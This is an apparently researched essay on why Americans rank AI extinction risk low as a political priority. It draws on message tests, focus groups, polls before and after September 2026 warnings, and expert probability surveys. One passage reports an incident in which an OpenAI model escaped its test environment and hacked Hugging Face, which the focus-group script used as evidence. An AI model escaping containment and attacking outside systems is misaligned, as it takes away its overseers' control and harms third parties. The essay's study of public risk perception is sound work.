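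People in the survey saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person did this 15 times and saw a typical message three or four times. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most compelling more often than least compelling, and below zero if they do the opposite.

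Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were in the middle, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children had similar scores, so the theme seems to be effective regardless of the wording.

In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, existential risk came last or second-to-last in most demographic groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although their abstract says it came last in every group. In YouGov's polling, young adults are also the group most concerned about AI ending humanity, so how well the message works may depend partly on how afraid people already are.

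The results for weapons of mass destruction complicate the conclusion that catastrophe doesn't mobilize people. This theme is also a catastrophic AI risk, because AI could help somebody build a weapon that kills millions. It outscored inequality and mental health, which are far closer to daily life, and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Remoteness from daily life therefore can't fully explain why existential risk scored low. People already know what a nuclear bomb or a plague does, and may find it harder to picture how AI would kill everyone by itself.

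The lowest rankings also depend on a small number of messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero. Existential risk had only three messages, so poor wording could have lowered its average in the same way. The people who chose the messages had also already argued that the theme would fail.

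### Weak concern or weak persuasion

A message may come last because people don't care about the danger or because they doubt it. They may also care a great deal but think a petition can't do anything about it, or already agree so fully that the message tells them nothing new. People only compared messages with one another, so the test can't show which reason applies, and some message would come last even if all 18 would bring people out to protest.

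Carla, the hypothetical home-care aide who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in four, would probably pick a message about jobs or children over one about extinction, because she knows what she would want her representative to do about jobs and children. Her choice would count against the extinction message even though she is very concerned about extinction.

Even the winning theme may not lead to much action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as political, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Nobody in the message test had to sign anything, so the ranking shows only which messages people find most compelling on a screen.

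Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score partly to people's wish to avoid reminders of death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results fit that explanation poorly, because headlines about extinction raised belief in the risk. If people dismissed the risk when it was mentioned, the headlines should have lowered belief or left it unchanged.

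Some evidence suggests that warnings fall short because they don't persuade people. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by Engagious, a consultancy that was developing arguments for AI safety rules, describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

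Between the rounds, details came out about an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story in its August script. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that the July groups had taken for scaremongering seemed plausible to the August groups.

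These were a handful of small groups, and the incident may not explain the whole change, because the script also had a new admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Still, people who are indifferent to the end of humanity would not become alarmed after hearing about a hack for a few minutes. At least some of what looks like weak concern is probably doubt that the danger is real, and a concrete event seems to reduce that doubt more than a famous name does.

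Web searches fit this pattern too. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction risk came out, but were rare even then. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. Searches about AI and suicide rose far more in August 2025, after news of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

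In July, participants in the focus groups supported all six policies in the script, such as incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Persuading people to be afraid may therefore add little to their support for such rules. It could still make the issue a higher priority for them, but the focus groups didn't measure that.

### An evening at Harvard

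A longer argument can move people who come to hear it. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may grasp human values better than earlier systems because they learn from human writing. Audience members answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

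Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Agreement with the 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of about two people, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, or about 11 people. Nearly everyone agreed at the start, so strong agreement had much more room to rise than overall agreement.

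People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it gave a higher probability afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none gave a higher probability and two gave a lower one.

The response of those 15 newcomers doesn't show that the public would respond the same way if it heard the case, because the newcomers had chosen to attend. People who find the idea absurd or too upsetting to think about stayed at home. The audience's median estimate was around 50% before anyone had spoken, compared with 15% in Rethink Priorities' national survey. Arguments that persuade people who already take the question seriously may not persuade someone who would turn off a video about it after ten seconds.

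The survey has other weaknesses that would push the results up. It had no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer the speaker had just argued for. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unimpressed.

Even at face value, the results show only what people believed and endorsed. Kestin and Soares did not ask anyone to rank AI against housing costs or health care. An audience member could have left strongly agreeing with the statement and still voted in November based on a different issue.

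### The warnings of September 2026

A far larger test of warnings came in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was quitting. He accused both companies of rushing toward a superintelligence that can improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

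The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

Hopkins (2026) reported in a personal newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, that Coxon's post had 104 million views within about a day and that the *Wall Street Journal* had covered it within hours. Headlines like TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) stated the danger plainly. The heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown. But the view count doesn't show how many Americans read the post, since one person can account for several views and many users of X live outside the United States.

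### The same questions before and after

Quinnipiac asked people before and after these events whether they expected AI to do them more good or more harm in daily life. The earlier results come from Quinnipiac University (2026) and the latest from the Quinnipiac University Poll of late September.

| Date | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
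| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The public's view of AI got worse in the year before the warnings and then stayed about the same. The March poll had 1,397 respondents, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, and the September poll had 1,202. For simple random samples of that size, the margin of error on the change is almost four points, and weighting makes it somewhat larger. The two-point drop is therefore within the margin of error, and a true rise of two or three points is still possible, but one as large as the earlier 11-point rise is not.

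The earlier rise looks like a response to everyday harms. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. More people also expected harm to education.

However, the question is about daily life, while the warnings were about extinction. Someone who read Coxon's post and came to expect extinction by 2040 could still say that AI helps her at work every day. The question is a fair test of whether alarm affected people's general view of AI, and apparently it didn't, but it doesn't measure well whether they became more afraid of extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% would be ideal for that, but the release gives no earlier figure to compare it with.

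In YouGov's series on AI ending humanity, concern has risen among liberals since 2023 and stayed flat among conservatives. The rise could have happened at any time in those three years, so some or all of it may predate Coxon's resignation. But the pattern matches Engagious's July finding that the executives' warnings convinced liberals more than conservatives.

Other polls suggest worry was growing. A YouGov poll of September 18–21 ran under a headline about concerns "rising quickly", and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported the same for Britain after a week of warnings. This needn't contradict Quinnipiac's findings, because people can see AI's risks as more serious without changing their minds about whether it does them more harm than good day to day. But the share saying AI is moving "too fast" was almost the same in Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's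 September one.

There is even less evidence on priorities. In Britain, the public's top three issues were the same in October as in June, and their shares were almost the same. In the United States, Jain reports that 6% of voters in a June poll listed AI among their top two issues, but none of the autumn polls that measured voters' issues is exactly comparable.

In the autumn NBC News and Cygnal polls, at most 3% of voters put AI or its data centers first. Even if nobody had put AI first before September, the warnings can have added at most a few points, unless they had a large effect that wore off within weeks. They may have had more effect on how many people considered AI important without putting it first. In AP-NORC's October poll, 35% counted AI among their most important voting issues, which could be well above what the same question would have found in August.

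Many people may also have missed the news. Most participants in the August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, and Navigator Research found in early October that most Americans still weren't familiar with Amodei. Suppose that three in ten adults took in the September warnings, and one in ten of those put AI higher on their list as a result. The national share would rise by three points, which a typical poll could not distinguish from chance. Warnings may therefore change the priorities of some people who hear them, even though the national figures hardly move. Testing this would take a survey that asks the same people to rank issues before a warning and again some weeks later, with a comparison group that doesn't get the warning.

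## By what standard is the public's concern too low?

The typical American puts the chance of extinction from AI higher than the typical researcher or forecaster does, so the public's concern isn't too low compared with expert estimates. The low priority people give AI is harder to defend on expected harm, at least if the chance of extinction is near 1% and governments can reduce it. But ranking prices above AI is often reasonable given a person's own beliefs.

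### What researchers and forecasters estimate

People in the field call a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe a "p(doom)". The best-known survey figures come from the research group AI Impacts, which in October 2023 questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the median answer to three questions about extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

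The 10% median came from a question about humans failing to control AI and suffering extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as a result. A broader question, about AI advances causing the same outcome in any way, had a median of 5%. Failing to control AI is only one route to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the pattern looks like the conjunction fallacy that YouGov saw in the public. The mean for the broader question was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average to more than three times the median.

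Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to do so. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median. This largely answers the objection about who responded, but it doesn't make the 5% a good forecast, and Grace calls the figures rough estimates.

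People with a record of accurate forecasting tend to give lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, such "superforecasters" gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the estimate for extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, and AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

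The newest panel estimates come from a survey conducted in May and June 2026 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

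| Group | Date | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
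| Expert panel, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

Higher figures often refer to disasters much smaller than extinction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. But a catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina did about $100 billion of damage, so the 21.5% is very weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

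Individual estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun at 10–20% and below 0.01%. In Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives the chance of that happening within a decade as above 10%, which he calls a personal view. His figure is at least twice the 2026 panel's median estimate for 2050 under rapid progress, even though it is for a worse outcome and a shorter period. Hubinger knows systems that outsiders can't examine, but people who already fear AI may be more likely to take a job like his.

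### Why 73% and 5% can't be compared

Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, and the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%. Comparing these figures doesn't show how much more alarmed the public is than researchers, because the 73% is the share of people who are concerned, not their estimate of the risk.

Suppose 100 people all put the chance of extinction at 5% and find that concerning. The share concerned is 100%, and the median estimate is 5%. If instead 40 people put the chance at 50% and are concerned, while 60 put it at zero and aren't, the share concerned falls to 40% and the median to zero, but the average estimate rises from 5% to 20%. Readers of a poll therefore can't infer how likely a group thinks the danger is from the share who worry, or how many people worry from the median estimate.

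A fair comparison between the public and researchers needs the same kind of answer from both. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%. Researchers surveyed a few months later gave a median of 5%, even though their question also covered permanent disempowerment. By that comparison, the public's belief in the danger is, if anything, too high.

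The public seems to think extinction is more likely than specialists do, but a smaller disaster less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Perhaps this is because films have made a robot takeover easier to picture than a software error in a power grid. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that many people mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when they explained AI's risks in their own words.

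### What experts worry about most

Experts are mostly less worried than the public about everyday harms from AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 US-based experts who had presented or published at AI conferences. Both groups were surveyed in the second half of 2024.

| View of AI | Public | Experts |
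|---|---|---|
| Positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about its growing use | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively | 62% | 53% |

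The specific concerns in the report didn't include extinction, so these figures can't show whether the public gives that risk too little weight. Someone optimistic about jobs and medicine may still put the chance of disaster at 5%. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more.

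Experts may be more optimistic because they know more, or because of who becomes an AI expert. Yam pointed out that they study AI or work in the industry, and people who thought it harmful might have left. Experts' views also seem to vary with their employer. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public judged 71 possible effects of AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging AI's overall value. So part of the disagreement is about values, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

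AI researchers' top worries also resemble the public's. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most. About 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment or control, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) came up more often. When Pew asked Americans to explain AI's risks, about one in ten of all adults mentioned control. The two questions were different, and the researchers' survey appears to be one that Grace says had a 4% response rate. Even so, the priority AI researchers give extinction is a low standard for the public to meet.

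AI researchers may themselves underestimate the danger. In the AI Impacts survey, 54% said the problem of advanced AI doing what people ask for rather than what they want was very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI researchers know little about the core ideas of AI safety. Researchers who have never studied an argument for extinction risk are poorly placed to judge whether it fails. People who have studied those arguments for years may have done so because they already found them convincing, so neither group can be treated as a neutral judge.

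### The expected-harm calculation

Expected harm is a common standard in other fields. As Saeri and colleagues note, ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1% chance of AI killing all of them amounts to about 82 million expected deaths (0.01 × 8.2 billion).

That total depends on a probability nobody can measure. The table varies this probability a hundredfold in each direction and spreads the deaths evenly over the years to 2100.

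| Chance of AI killing everyone by 2100 | Expected deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 820,000 | about 11,000 |
| 1% | 82 million | about 1.1 million |
| 100% | 8.2 billion | about 110 million |

The top row is roughly the highest estimate that LeCun would accept. If he is right, AI extinction is one of the world's minor causes of death, and voters are right to ignore it when choosing a representative. The superforecasters' 0.38% implies 31 million expected deaths, or about 420,000 a year. At 1%, the expected deaths are about as many as those from road accidents, which kill around 1.2 million people a year. Hubinger's 10% would mean 820 million expected deaths within a decade, or 82 million a year, which is more than now die of all causes together.

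The road comparison also shows a weakness of this standard, which is that voters don't rank issues by deaths. Few people would name road safety as their top voting issue, although cars are almost certain to kill over a million people every year. Voters have other legitimate interests, such as being able to pay the rent. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out future generations, and people who count them think extinction would be far worse than 8.2 billion deaths.

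A full calculation would also include AI's benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts of a ten-year increase in life expectancy under rapid progress. Someone with an incurable illness could reasonably accept some added risk of catastrophe for faster medical research, though their grandchildren might not.

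### Tiny probabilities and limited influence

Multiplying an enormous harm by an unreliable probability gives an unreliable answer. If a respondent says 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind, but would say one in a million after more thought, the expected deaths fall from 82 million to 8,200. Grace discusses a version of this objection, that people with little practice using probabilities say 5% when they mean something far smaller.

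Philosophers have a more extreme example, called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A rule can't be right if following it means accepting every such offer. But the objection is much weaker against estimates of 1% or 5%, which are ordinary probabilities. People insure their homes against fire even though a fire in any given year is less likely than that.

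The other objection is that a risk should affect a decision only to the extent that the decision would change the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1%, and a strict law would cut it to 0.9%. The law would prevent 8.2 million expected deaths. Now suppose that electing one candidate for Congress instead of her opponent would raise the law's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. Her victory would save 8,200 lives on average, which is more than most differences between two candidates could plausibly save. The figure would be zero if both candidates would vote the same way on the law, or if the law only moved the research abroad.

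The small chance that any single vote decides the race doesn't affect this comparison, because it reduces the weight of every issue by the same factor. A voter needs to know how much the candidates differ and whether the remedy works, but public information about both is poor.

Experts think the risk can be reduced. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, in the study's broad sense, from 18 of 24 types of AI risk if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, only five types carried that much risk. The 2026 panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress differ by eight percentage points, and a catastrophe by its definition kills at least 820 million people. If the estimates are right and policy could move the world from rapid to slow progress, it would prevent at least 66 million expected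 deaths (8% of 820 million). It is generous to assume policy could do this, since no single government controls the pace of AI.

### Judging voters by their own beliefs

In The Argument's poll, voters who thought extinction from AI was likely were hardly more likely than others to list AI among their top issues. Whether that is inconsistent depends on how much they thought an election could reduce the risk.

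Carla, the invented home-care aide, thinks there is a one in four chance that an AI catastrophe will kill most people within 50 years. That is about 0.6% a year if the risk is spread evenly. If she is in her forties, that adds at least as much to her chance of dying in a given year as all the usual causes combined. Having her rent due sooner doesn't justify ignoring the threat, because by her own estimate it isn't remote.

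A voter who thinks AI poses a serious risk can consistently rank housing first if neither candidate has a credible plan for AI. Similarly, a patient with a serious illness may spend the morning arguing with the landlord because no treatment is available that day.

This defense has limits. If one candidate offered a remedy Carla believed in and she still voted on housing, her ranking would be hard to reconcile with her one-in-four estimate. She would also have reason to act between elections, for example by asking candidates about AI before they settle on their platforms. Rules for AI take years to write, so waiting until the danger is close could leave too little time.

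The public as a whole could underweight the risk and create too little pressure for action, even if each voter is acting rationally. Candidates ignore AI safety because voters don't ask about it, and voters don't ask because no candidate offers anything on it.

Yam reports that 36% of Americans thought people were making AI a smaller deal than it really is, and another 36% thought people were describing its importance about right. But respondents may have been thinking of jobs or medicine rather than catastrophe.

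### If catastrophe is very unlikely

Sceptics think the public's fear is mistaken. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. They expect it to spread through society over decades, giving people time to find and fix its failures. They consider a catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI speculative, and argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a tested theory to base them on.

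If they are right, voters who rank AI below health care are correct to do so. The 27% of voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely would be badly mistaken, as would many of the adults who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. Excessive fear could also lead to rules that delay useful medicines or leave advanced AI in the hands of a few licensed companies, and it could draw legislators' time away from fraud and discrimination that AI makes easier today.

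The sceptics' two arguments, that AI will spread slowly and that forecasts are unreliable, don't fully support each other. If nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, nobody can know that it is negligible. An unknown risk might be 0.01% or 10%, and the average of those two is about 5%. Calling the public's fear an error requires a positive reason to think the risk is small, and only the first argument provides one.

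People who think the risk is substantial also point to its severity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, argues that people tend to dismiss unlikely events as unrealistic, even though a small chance of a very severe outcome can be as worrying as a larger chance of a milder one. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) goes further and argues that preventing extinction should override other priorities, since efforts to make society resilient are pointless if nobody survives. That argument is too strong, because followed strictly it would put every possible cause of extinction, however unlikely, ahead of hunger.

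Grace's more modest answer to the complaint about unreliable numbers is that governments rely on a guess about the future whether they rush a technology or restrict it, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know the field. Sceptics can accept this and still prefer policies that help however likely catastrophe turns out to be, such as better defenses against cyberattacks.

The answer then depends largely on whether smaller AI disasters would come first. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected warning events to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident. If clear warnings come in time, voters can put prices first now and change their priorities later. If the first major AI disaster is also the worst, the public would have to make AI risk a priority before seeing one.
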